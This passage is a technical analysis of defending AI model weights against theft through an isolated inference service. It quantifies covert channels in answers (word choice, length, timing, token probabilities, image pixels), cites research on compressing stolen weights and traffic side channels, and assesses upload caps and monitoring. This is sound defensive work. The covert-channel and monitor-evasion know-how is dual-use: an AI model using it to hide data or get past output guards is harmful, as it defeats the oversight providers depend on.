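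Agents also gain little from streaming, because a program usually cannot run a command until it has received all of it. Sending each step as one record therefore adds almost nothing to the working time and gives the guard a complete message to check. The user can no longer watch the model write, but the agent can still report its progress after every step.

For agents, false alarms are a more serious problem than delay. Suppose the inbound screen wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless inputs, as in the earlier prompt-screening example. A chat user would get an unexplained refusal about once in a thousand prompts. An agent session of 81 steps would have a nearly 8% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the errors are independent. The agent could sometimes recover by rephrasing the input or choosing another tool, but the provider would still have to make the screen more lenient for agents or accept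 many broken sessions.

Overnight batch jobs, such as classifying a million customer reviews, can tolerate almost any delay. The server can send whole answers, and the guard can hold them for hours while slower filters run. Batch work can also run when traffic is low, so the provider needs fewer guards for the same daily total. Some interactive customers might also accept whole answers after a delay. OpenAI's *Changelog* links to guides for a background mode as well as streaming, and developers who already run long requests in the background do not need the answers streamed.

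### Long prompts, images and tool results

For text chat, the inbound traffic is about as easy to carry as the outbound. If each of the two billion daily prompts contained 1,000 tokens, including the conversation so far, the inbound guards would receive about 740 Mbit/s. If each were instead an agent request of 75,000 tokens, the middle of the range in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, it would be about 300 kB long, and the total would rise to 56 Gbit/s, 150 times the outbound text. The guard's size limit would also need to rise, because a limit of 100 kB would suit most chats but reject more than half of these agent requests. In a public trace that the paper uses for comparison, about a third of requests exceeded 200,000 input tokens.

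The screen for hostile prompts would be even harder to run at this scale than the guard. A classifier that reads every input token would have to process 1.7 billion tokens a second, while the protected model writes 11.6 million. It would also delay each step. At 100,000 tokens a second per request, it would take 0.75 seconds to read a 75,000-token prompt, several times the allowance in the latency budget.

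Most of the text an agent sends to the model has crossed the boundary before, because the agent's program commonly resends the entire conversation at every step, with the latest tool result added at the end. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that conversations in runs on a set of software repair tasks opened with tens of thousands of tokens, while later turns added on the order of hundreds. The inference side can therefore store the conversation and accept only the additions.

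Suppose a session of 80 steps opens with 30,000 tokens and adds 500 at each later step. Without storage inside the isolated network, the program sends about 4 million tokens through the guard, even without counting the model's replies. Storage reduces this to 69,500, which is 57 times less. Providers already have a financial reason to keep earlier text close to the model. In IT之家's price list for the Ultrafast tier, fresh input costs $60 per million tokens, while input the server has already processed and stored costs $6.

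Storing conversations inside the isolated network has drawbacks, however. Users' text stays there longer, and each step of a conversation has to go to a place that holds the earlier steps. The inbound screen also receives only the newest fragment each time, so an attacker could spread an instruction over several additions that each look harmless. To catch this, the screen would need its own copy of the conversation, or at least a summary. It would still avoid most of the repeated computation, since it could keep its earlier calculations as the main model does.

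Documents and images put far more bytes through the inbound guard than typed prompts do. In Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, one in five searches involves voice, images or documents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. If one in five of the reference service's prompts came with a 1 MB file, the files would add 400 TB a day, or 37 Gbit/s. A link could carry this, but the guard would have to decode and rebuild about 4,600 files every second. The provider can reduce the load by extracting the text from documents on the users' side. A 50,000-word report is less than 300 kB as plain text, but the model doesn't receive the layout or the pictures.

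Speech can similarly cross the boundary as text or as sound. If a program outside the boundary turns the user's voice into text and the answer back into a voice, the guards carry only about 100 bits a second in each direction while someone is talking. A model that works with sound directly can respond to tone and hesitation, but compressed speech is harder to check than text and needs perhaps 24,000 bits a second, more than 200 times as much.

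Generated pictures and video would make up most of the outbound traffic. If 1% of the two billion daily answers included a 1 MB image, the images would add 20 TB a day, five times as much as all the text. A ten-second video clip at 5 Mbit/s takes about 6 MB, so clips in one answer out of a thousand would add another 12.5 TB a day. A provider could avoid most of this traffic by running a separate, less valuable image model on the users' side. The protected model would describe the picture in a few hundred tokens, and the outside model would draw it. The results would probably be worse than those of a model that handles words and pictures together, but the outbound guard would have to carry only text.

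## Output rate limits and the time needed to leak the weights

A provider cannot close the covert channel in its answers while the service keeps running. It can only monitor the channel and limit its rate, as Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out. How much a limit helps depends on how long the whole weights file would take to leak through it:

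leak time = size of the weights ÷ (tokens per day × hidden bits per token × receiver's share of the traffic)

The time needed to leak the weights, in days, is T = S / (N × b × f), where S is the size of the weights in bits, N is the number of output tokens the service sends per day, b is the number of hidden bits in each token, and f is the fraction of those tokens that reach the receiver. In the reference case, S is 8×10^12 and N is 10^12, so T is 8 / (b × f) days.

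The formula assumes that the attacker controls every inference server, sends each piece of the file only once and loses no data in transit, so a real theft would take somewhat longer. The provider can't reduce N much without turning customers away, so most defences are designed to reduce b or f.

### How many bits fit in a token

The value of b is highest, at about 32 bits per token, if the server can send any characters, since a token is about four characters of eight bits each. Malicious code would then send the weights file in place of the answers. Users would receive gibberish, and a guard that blocks random-looking strings would stop the transfer. A limit that only counts bits must still allow for this worst case.

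If the guard checks only that an answer consists of valid tokens, the server can choose any tokens from the model's vocabulary. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, a choice among four carries two bits, and a choice among about 131,000 carries 17. The answer is still nonsense, but it consists of real words and word fragments.

An attacker has far less choice of tokens if the answer must read naturally. After "The capital of France is", the model gives almost all the probability to "Paris", and a server that wrote anything else would give a wrong answer. The attacker can hide data only where several continuations are plausible. Entropy measures this freedom in bits. It is the sum of −p × log2(p) over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits and a 99/1 split gives only 0.08.

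Rinberg and colleagues cite a proof that a hidden message cannot contain more information than the entropy of the text that carries it, and they note that known methods come close to this limit. Ordinary prose averages roughly 1 bit of entropy per token. The receiver can raise this average by requesting less predictable text, such as a table of random digits, for which an honest answer has more than 3 bits of entropy per digit.

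The lowest value used here, 0.03 bits per token, is roughly what an attacker may still leak undetected if the provider recomputes answers on a trusted machine and investigates deviations.

| Hidden bits per token | What the server can send | All traffic reaches the receiver | 0.1% reaches the receiver | All traffic, weights compressed to a quarter | 0.1%, weights compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
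| 32 | Any characters | 6 hours | 250 days | 1.5 hours | 63 days |
| 17 | Any tokens from the vocabulary | 11 hours | 1.3 years | 2.8 hours | 118 days |
| 1 | Natural-looking text | 8 days | 22 years | 2 days | 5.5 years |
| 0.03 | Text that passes a replay check | 267 days | 730 years | 67 days | 183 years |

Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks into three kinds by speed. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model. In the column for all traffic, the first two rows are fast leaks, the third gives the team about a week, and the last would take up much of the time a frontier model stays valuable.

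A low leak rate protects only large files. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker can leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of ordinary length. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise accept that such rates may slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets. If the attacker has already stolen an encrypted backup of the weights, its key can be worth as much as the model, so the inference servers should not hold any key that decrypts a backup.

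### How much of the traffic reaches the receiver

An attacker who has also broken into the gateway can read every answer, so f equals 1. A provider that expects attacks by a capable state should plan for this. If the outbound guard encrypts the answers before they reach the gateway, the receiver has to obtain them another way.

The obvious way for the receiver to collect the leaked data is to open accounts. In the reference case, 0.1% of the traffic is a billion tokens a day, or two million answers. An erasure code can spread the file over many pieces so that the receiver can rebuild it from any large enough set of them. The malicious code could therefore put data into every answer without knowing which accounts belong to the receiver.

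*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that an attacker could control up to 0.2% of a service's users before the activity became easy to detect. For a service with 100 million daily users, that is 200,000 accounts. The 0.2% figure is a guess, and it counts users rather than traffic. A few thousand accounts that run coding agents all day could receive as much text as a much larger number of ordinary chat users.

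The receiver may also have to pay for the answers. If the service charges $10 per million output tokens, a billion tokens a day would cost $10,000 a day, which is little for a state. Leaking the whole file at 1 bit per token would take 8×10^12 tokens and cost $80 million, about what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. At 0.03 bits per token, it would cost $2.7 billion, well above the $1 billion budget of the adversary in the SL5 draft. Free accounts, a hacked gateway or answers that other people post online would reduce the cost, so a provider can't rely on cost to prevent a leak.

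### Compressing the stolen weights

The attacker can also reduce S. A model's weights are numbers, called parameters, and developers commonly store each one in 16 bits during training. Many then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. An attacker can round much more coarsely than a provider, because the stolen file doesn't need to work well immediately. The attacker can unpack it on their own computers and repair the damage with further training.

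Brown and colleagues tested this idea. Their method splits each layer's weights into small groups and sorts similar groups into clusters. It stores one typical pattern for each cluster and a short number for each group that identifies its cluster. It repeats this process up to four times on the remaining error. To recover the model, the team rebuilt the approximate weights and trained them on fresh text. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

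| Model | Bits per parameter | Original score | Score after compression and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The first row shows the most alarming result: the compressed model took up about a fourteenth of its original size and lost only 1.6 points. The repair used a billion tokens, compared with seven trillion in the original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the stolen file.

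The larger model did much worse at a similar level of compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was harder to compress or simply needed more repair. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could perhaps be compressed by a factor of 160. But for that model they only compared the compressed weights with the originals, and did not fully test how well the compressed model worked. Applying their headline range of 16 to 100 times to any frontier model is therefore an extrapolation.

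How much the reference file can be compressed depends on how the provider stores the weights. If 1 TB holds 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, compression to a quarter of that size leaves 4 bits per parameter, which is already common in normal service. If it holds two trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the same compression leaves 1 bit per parameter, and the damage to the model is harder to predict. In the first case, a factor of four is a sensible minimum for planning, and a cautious provider would allow for a factor of 16. Compression by a factor of 16 would cut the leak time from 8 days to 12 hours at 1 bit per token, and from 267 days to 17 at 0.03 bits.

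Brown and colleagues use a similar leak-time formula and add a chance of detection. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The attacker receives ten pages of text a day through each of 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of the bits carry hidden data. The theft takes about 6,000 days without compression, or 188 days if the weights are compressed to 1/32 of their size. If the provider has a 0.1% daily chance of discovering the attack, the uncompressed theft has a 0.2% chance of success and the compressed theft has an 83% chance. If each user also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days.

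The daily chance of 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation keeps it constant however much data the attacker sends. But the example still shows that a delay shorter than the model's useful life is valuable, because each extra day gives the provider another chance to notice.

The team also tried to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress, which would extend an eight-day leak by less than a day. A provider can also regularly rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, so that pieces leaked in different weeks no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can convert the pieces of a layer back into a standard arrangement and reuse them with a little training, although relearning a whole model this way was much harder. They had more success with hidden marks that record where and when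 a copy was made, though these help only after a theft. The marks survived further training, but the team did not test them against a thief who tries to remove them.

An attacker might instead use the provider's chips to train a smaller imitation of the model and then smuggle that out. The training would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

### A 2024 proposal for upload limits

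Model weights are much larger than most secrets that spies want, such as emails or source code. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that this size gives the defender an advantage. His post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes limiting the total data that leaves the inference servers. If the limit is low enough, even an attacker who controls every server cannot get the weights out over the network and has to enter the building.

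Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of achieving this fairly cheaply. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee. He stressed that he was not a security expert and that no specialist had reviewed the post.

Greenblatt based his optimism on an economic argument. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how best to divide computing power between a model's size and the length of its training, suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a company's best model generated vastly more tokens than it had trained on, the company would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected the number of tokens such a model generates to stay within a factor of ten or a hundred of the number it trained on, and possibly close to its number of parameters. He conceded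 that this would not hold for cheaper models, which companies design for heavy use.

The proposal's second part is to compress the answers. An inner data centre holds the protected model, and an outer one serves users. Each has a copy of a weaker model that the company could accept losing. The outer centre sends in the prompt with a request number and a random seed. The protected model writes the answer, and the weaker model predicts each token of it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that gives likely events short codes, then records only what the weaker model failed to predict. The outer centre uses its copy of the weaker model to restore the full text.

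Greenblatt thought this could plausibly reduce an answer to 0.1 bits per token. His colleague Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in a small experiment using answers generated without randomness. The results improved with larger models, but Redwood Research considered 0.1 bits unlikely without further steps, such as training the protected model to write more predictably.

This kind of compression helps security because hidden data can never exceed the total data on the link. If the link carries 0.1 bits per token, malicious code can leak at most 0.1 bits per token. In the reference case, this raises the shortest possible leak time from 6 hours to 80 days. At 1 bit per token, it would be 8 days.

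Both copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, or the restored text will be wrong. Rinberg and colleagues note that AI chips often give slightly different results when the same calculation runs alongside a different mix of requests, so the provider would need specially controlled software. The outbound guard also cannot read the compressed data, so the provider would have to restore the text before checking it, which means running a language model on data from a possibly hostile server. A guard designer would normally avoid putting anything so complicated at the boundary.

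### Objections and later volumes

Readers objected that public services operate at too large a scale. One calculated that if each chat session leaked 128 bytes, a 0.64 TB model would take decades to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but only a few months at a billion. In the reference case, two billion answers a day with 128 hidden bytes each would leak 1 TB in about four days. Greenblatt replied that he expected a company's most capable model to produce total output comparable in size to its weights, and that the method depends on this.

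He later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had turned to smaller models that do more computation for each answer. But this shift also helped the strategy, since the intermediate reasoning usually doesn't need to leave the data centre. A later reviewer expected models to start growing again in 2026, which would make upload limits more attractive.

Greenblatt's forecast for a future GPT-6 shows how much the time needed to leak the weights depends on the size of the model. He assumed 100 TB of weights and a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 8×10^14 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, these books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. He later estimated an output of 2×10^14 tokens in six months, based on OpenAI's reported output in 2024.

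That forecast of traffic is very close to the reference case, which produces 1.8×10^14 tokens in six months, but Greenblatt's imagined model is 100 times larger than the reference model. Six months of compressed answers from the reference service take up about 2.3 TB, which is about 2% of the size of Greenblatt's model but more than twice the size of the reference model. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so an outsider can't say which case is closer to the truth today. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use in a calculation of network traffic in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, has 671 billion parameters and takes up 1.3 TB at two bytes per parameter.

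Greenblatt also pointed out that an upload limit does not stop an attacker who controls the servers from running the model there for their own purposes, without monitoring. He thought this was probably much less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

### The hard cap in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave, under SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration. The limit is the draft's last line of defence, and Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if nobody notices the attack. The company chooses the rate based on the size of the model and how long it wants the weights protected. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted disks under guard.

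A link that takes a year (31.5 million seconds) to carry the reference weights (8×10^12 bits) runs at about 254 kbit/s, a few times the speed of a telephone modem. It carries 2.7 GB a day, which is 685 million tokens of plain text without headers, or 0.07% of what the reference service generates.

| How the answers cross the link | Bits per token | Tokens per day | Share of the reference service |
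|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 20 tokens with the headers assumed earlier | 130 | 168 million | 0.02% |
| Plain text without headers | 32 | 685 million | 0.07% |
| Token numbers instead of characters | 17 | 1.3 billion | 0.13% |
| Compressed to roughly the level of Roger's experiment | 1 | 22 billion | 2.2% |
| Compressed to Greenblatt's optimistic estimate | 0.1 | 219 billion | 22% |

Headers count toward the output limit because a compromised server may be able to hide data in them, and a simple hardware limit doesn't distinguish them from text. Greenblatt proposed a custom network protocol that bundles text from many answers under one short identifying number. This would nearly eliminate the header overhead, but the guard would then have to separate the bundled text.

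Thiergart and colleagues describe several ways to save bandwidth. The company can remove a model's reasoning tokens before an answer leaves the enclave, combine many results into a summary, or send only the part the recipient needs. It can also move a system that reads a lot of model output into the enclave, so that output never crosses the boundary. In research, the protected model can send out a brief plan and leave the details to a less capable model outside.

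Some of these methods suit a public service. If four-fifths of the output is reasoning that users never see, removing it lets the same link carry five times as many answers. The link could then carry 0.34% of the reference service as plain text. If the text were also compressed to Greenblatt's 0.1 bits per token, the link could just carry the whole service. That result assumes an unproven compression rate, headers that take up almost no space, and a thief who does not compress the weights.

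The last assumption is unsafe because the attacker may be able to compress the weights. Over a 254 kbit/s link, compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the time needed to leak it from a year to three months, and compressing it to a sixteenth would cut the time to 23 days. To make the leak take a full year even if the file is compressed to a quarter, the provider would have to reduce the rate to 63 kbit/s and the plain-text service to 171 million tokens a day.

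The draft requires other controls when the weights are not much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network, as in the reference case. A cap could still suit a restricted service. At 685 million tokens a day, a company could send about 1.4 million answers of 500 tokens, enough for 137,000 people to ask ten questions each. It might offer its most valuable model to selected businesses or researchers under this cap and serve the public with a model it worries less about losing. If it ran the protected model at several sites, they would have to share the allowance.

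### Hardware caps, software accounting and account limits

The provider can cap output with very simple hardware, either a transmitter that physically cannot send faster than the chosen rate or a small device with fixed logic that counts bits and stops transmission at a quota. Code on the inference servers cannot change either of them. The cap's weakness is that it treats every bit alike, so it has to be low enough to be safe even if the attacker uses the whole link.

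Limiting the output rate is harder because users ask more questions in the afternoon than at night. If a link can carry twice the average load to handle the busiest hour, malicious code can fill the spare capacity at other times and leak data at up to twice the average rate. A daily quota enforced by the same hardware fixes this by allowing a busy hour but not a full day at that speed. An attacker could use up the quota and shut down the service, but the provider would notice immediately and would still have its weights.

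With software accounting, the provider can compare the tokens each server generated with the bytes that left the building and the answers customers paid for. It can also detect a server whose answers have become longer. But someone who controls a server can falsify its counters, so the measurements have to come from outside the server. Redwood Research suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre and sending copies to several independent monitors, some of them built from unusual hardware so that they don't all share a back door.

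Traffic counting also needs to be fast enough to catch a theft before it finishes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype that measures traffic between machines to check whether a company is secretly training a model, but the same equipment could also be used to detect stolen weights. Software on each machine reported its counters every 15 seconds, and the team averaged the results over five minutes. The machines' 100 Gbit/s link could carry the 1 TB reference file in 80 seconds, so the theft could be over before the average showed anything unusual. This kind of alarm is therefore useful only if the link is already slow.

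Limiting the link's speed to match normal traffic is not enough by itself to stop the weights from leaking. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 modern chips running a model like DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s for its text, at two bytes per token. That rate is very low for a data centre, but a link running at that speed could still transfer 1 TB in a little over eight days.

Account limits restrict how much output a receiver can collect. If the provider allows each account 100,000 output tokens a day, a receiver needs 10,000 accounts to obtain 0.1% of the reference traffic. Identity checks and payment records make it harder to open that many accounts. But large business customers need higher limits, and an attacker with state backing could set up a real company. Account limits also don't restrict an attacker who reads the answers at the gateway or collects those that honest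 users publish.

Only the hardware cap sets a minimum leak time no matter how many servers and accounts the attacker controls. The other two are worth adding because they may expose the attack or slow it further. NIST's control also requires regular exfiltration tests. A provider could plant a harmless test file on an inference server and have its own staff try to smuggle it out. This would test the cap and show whether anyone noticed the attempt.

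### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists egress bandwidth controls among the new security measures, along with controls on employees' software and a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions. Anthropic designed these measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers, a much lower standard than SL5.

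At the time, the company expected to eventually set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for an attacker to remove the weights before being detected. This goal relies on someone noticing the attack, whereas the cap in the SL5 draft is meant to protect the weights even if nobody does.

Anthropic has since moved closer to isolated serving. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. But by 19 October 2026 it had built prototype environments, without matching physical protection, to find out how much air-gapped work would slow its staff down. It also planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

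The same update reports that Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic. A digital signature lets the recipient check which system sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Signing supports software accounting because a gateway can reject tokens that no approved server has signed, but it does not stop a compromised server from hiding data in an answer and then signing it. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights.

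The public roadmap omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take without knowing the output rate limits and the size of the models.

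## Fixed formats, message lengths and timing

The leak times so far are based only on data hidden in the tokens of an answer. A compromised inference server can also hide pieces of the weights in the answer's length, in the timing of its parts, and in the extra fields that most services send with the text, such as an identifier and a token count.

### What leaves with an answer besides its words

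Malicious code can leak data by making answers slightly longer or shorter. If an even number of tokens stands for 0 and an odd number for 1, every answer carries one bit, and a finer encoding carries more. The malicious code can also delay a token by a few milliseconds, which no user would notice. Ordinary internet delays make this signal harder for a distant receiver to read, but an attacker at the gateway could read it clearly.

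Some APIs return the probability that the model gave to each token and to a few alternatives. Computers store these as long decimals, and the customer can't tell what the last digits should be. Services also label each response with a random identifier, and encrypted weights look just as random. The choice of which requests fail, and which error code the server returns for them, also carries information.

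Providers use usage counts to bill customers. The gateway can count the tokens in the visible answer, but it has to rely on the server's count for reasoning that stayed inside the isolated network. Generated files contain metadata, such as a creation time, the name of the software and a comment field. Data can be hidden in this metadata or, for images, in the picture itself. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of changing the last bit of each pixel's values, which leaves the image looking the same.

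The estimates below are for the reference case and assume that the receiver sees every answer.

| Channel | Assumption | Average bits per answer | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Five numbers per token, with 16 free bits in each | 40,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Pixels | A one-megapixel image in 1% of answers, one bit per colour value | 31,000 | 3 hours |
| Arrival times | One bit per token | 500 | 8 days |
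| Identifier | 128 random bits | 128 | 31 days |
| Count of hidden reasoning tokens | Any number from 0 to 4,095 | 12 | 333 days |
| Length | Any length up to 4,096 tokens | 12 | 333 days |
| Error codes | 16 codes, with 1% of requests failing | 0.12 | 91 years |

The first two channels are faster than replacing every answer with raw data, which would take 6 hours. The provider can easily leave out the probabilities or round them heavily. The guard can assign the identifiers, and the provider can bill hidden reasoning in steps of 1,000 tokens, so that the token count carries less than 3 bits.

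Images are the hardest to fix. A program outside the server can write a new file without metadata and recompress the picture, which destroys the lowest bits. But the attacker can make slightly larger changes that survive compression.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not how large it is or when it was sent. An eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider can record both.

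In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) reconstructed chatbot answers from message sizes alone. Many services at the time sent each token as soon as the model produced it, without padding, so the size of the encrypted message revealed the number of characters in the token. An eavesdropper would see the sentence "I need more details about your rash." as the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word.

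Many sentences fit such a sequence, so the team trained language models to find the most likely one, using more than half a million answers generated with OpenAI's GPT-4. One model predicted the opening segment of an answer, roughly a sentence. Another predicted each later segment, using the previous prediction as context. On 10,000 test answers, the method recovered the topic of 55% of opening segments and reconstructed 29% very accurately. For whole answers, the rates fell to 38% and 5.5%.

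After the team reported the problem, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare changed its AI services to add a string of random length to every token they stream.

Padding each token to the same size still leaks information if the number of tokens per message varies. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. The large model accepts more drafted tokens when the text is predictable, so some messages carry more tokens than others. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) used this variation to identify prompts and responses with over 50% accuracy, even when every token was padded to the maximum size.

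Sending tokens in groups gives the eavesdropper less detail. The size of a message then reveals only the total length of the group, according to *NetEcho* (2025), which surveys seven kinds of deployment. But this may still be enough to recognise a topic.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted messages reveal a conversation's topic, using 28 commercial models. They had a language model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each version 100 times, mixed in with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the message sizes and the gaps between messages, and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

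For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines how many alarms are correct with how many target conversations it finds. Guessing would score about 50%. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could still pick out a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. They extrapolated this from a test with far fewer unrelated conversations, and real traffic is messier.

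The common defences only partly protected GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect. Random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but required two to three times as much traffic. Groups of five worked much better on most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made current attacks impractical, though better attacks might change that.

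OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), which announced the research, also describes an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr that used variations in timing.

The servers in these studies leaked information by accident. A compromised server could leak it deliberately and much more efficiently, for example by choosing between "big" and "large" to encode a bit. The two words differ in length by two characters, so if the server streams single tokens, anyone who can tap the provider's outgoing cable can read the hidden bits from the message sizes. They see all the traffic and need neither an account nor a decryption key. Encrypting answers at the outbound guard therefore doesn't keep hidden data from an intruder at the gateway unless the guard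 also controls message sizes and timing.

### A fixed record on a fixed clock

The outbound guard can put every answer into the same form. The outbound record keeps its request number, sequence number and end marker, but each piece of text becomes a block of constant size. The guard takes the request number from its own list and counts the blocks itself. The record has no field for probabilities or comments, and every failure produces the same error message.

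The text also needs a single normal form. Unicode lets a program write "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on the screen. The server could use that choice to leak a bit, so the guard always writes the single character. The guard also fills the unused space in the last block with zeros. The server must not add this padding itself, because it could fill the space with weights.

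The guard then encrypts the blocks and releases them at regular intervals, regardless of when the server delivered them. If the server misses a deadline, the gap is a signal, so the guard should end the answer there. The start time is harder to standardize because long prompts take longer to process than short ones. If the guard releases the first block only on a whole second and the plausible waits span eight seconds, there are eight possible start times, which can carry at most 3 bits.

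Block size determines how much an answer's length reveals. The comparison below uses a 500-token answer from a service that allows up to 4,096 tokens and generates 50 per second. At four bytes per token, a 64-token block holds 256 bytes of text and a 512-token block holds 2,048.

| | Single tokens | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks needed | 500 | 8 | 1 |
| Padding | None | 12 tokens | 12 tokens |
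| Delay before the first block | 0.02 s | 1.28 s | 10.24 s |
| Lengths an eavesdropper can distinguish | 4,096 | 64 | 8 |
| Maximum information in the length | 12 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits |
| Time to leak the weights through length alone | 333 days | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |

The padding is the same for both block sizes only because 500 is just below 512. A 520-token answer would need 56 tokens of padding in blocks of 64 and 504 in blocks of 512. Large blocks delay short answers the most. A 50-token answer is ready after one second, but the guard has to hold it until the full 10.24 seconds have passed, because sending it early would reveal that it was short.

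The leak times in the last row are also best-case figures for the attacker. To leak as much as possible through answer length, the server would have to use all lengths equally often, which would raise the average answer from 500 tokens to about 2,000. The provider would notice this in its computing costs.

McDonald and Bar Or describe uniform padding at a fixed rate as strong protection that adds considerable bandwidth use and delay. The bandwidth matters little for a text service. With the headers assumed earlier, the reference service would need about 0.74 Gbit/s with blocks of 64, half what it needs with blocks of 20. An added delay of 1.28 seconds is acceptable in a chat but unpleasant in a voice call.

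Padding hides an answer's length only from people who cannot decrypt it. A paying customer can decrypt it, discard the zeros and count the words. That customer also sees the choice of words, which a fixed format does not restrict, so the leak time for natural-looking text remains 8 days. The format is still worth having because recomputing answers lets a provider check their wording but not when the server sent each piece.

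### Timing signals in acknowledgements

The path that carries prompts could also leak information through timing if the provider let the isolated side send an acknowledgement back for each prompt. Acknowledgements would make the service more reliable, but malicious code on the isolated side could encode information in their timing.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a device for this problem. The Pump sits between a "low" system that sends messages and a "high" system that receives them. It stores each message in a buffer and acknowledges it immediately, without waiting for the high system to read it. While the buffer has space, the acknowledgement always takes the same time, so it reveals nothing about the high system.

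An attacker with code on both sides can defeat the simple version. The high side stops reading until the buffer is full. After that, the Pump can accept a new message only when the high side removes an old one, so the high side controls the timing again. It can wait time t before removing a message to send a 0, and 2t to send a 1.

Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much this channel can carry. Let N(k) be the number of different messages that take a total time k. The last signal in a message took either t or 2t, so

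N(k) = N(k − t) + N(k − 2t)

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers. The number of possible messages grows by a factor of about 1.618 for every additional t, which gives about 0.69 bits per t (log2 of 1.618). Using more than two waiting times raises the limit to at most 1 bit per t. If t is a millisecond, one connection can leak up to 1,000 bits a second, and leaking the reference weights at that rate would take about 250 years.

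The full design adds random delays to the acknowledgements, which makes the signals harder to read. Kang and Moskowitz chose the delays so that legitimate traffic loses almost no speed. Simply slowing the acknowledgements down would also limit the leak, but it would slow legitimate traffic as much as the leak.

A public AI service could use a pump for its prompts. If each acknowledgement carried one hidden bit, two billion acknowledgements a day would take 11 years to leak the weights, even without random delays. The Pump does not help with the answers, however. Kang and Moskowitz considered only messages from low to high, but an AI service's main problem is traffic from high to low.

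### Narrow outputs

A provider can require the model to choose from a short list of permitted answers instead of writing freely. If the guard accepts only "yes" or "no", an answer carries at most 1 bit. In general, a choice among n permitted answers carries at most log2(n) bits. The guard can enforce this limit by checking each answer against the list, without understanding the question or having a copy of the model.

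| Output | Maximum hidden data | Time to leak the weights at two billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 11 years |
| One of 1,000 categories | 10 bits | 1.1 years |
| A ranking of ten items | 22 bits | 6 months |
| 500 tokens of natural text | About 500 bits | 8 days |
| A one-megapixel image, lowest bits only | 3.1 million bits | Under 2 minutes |

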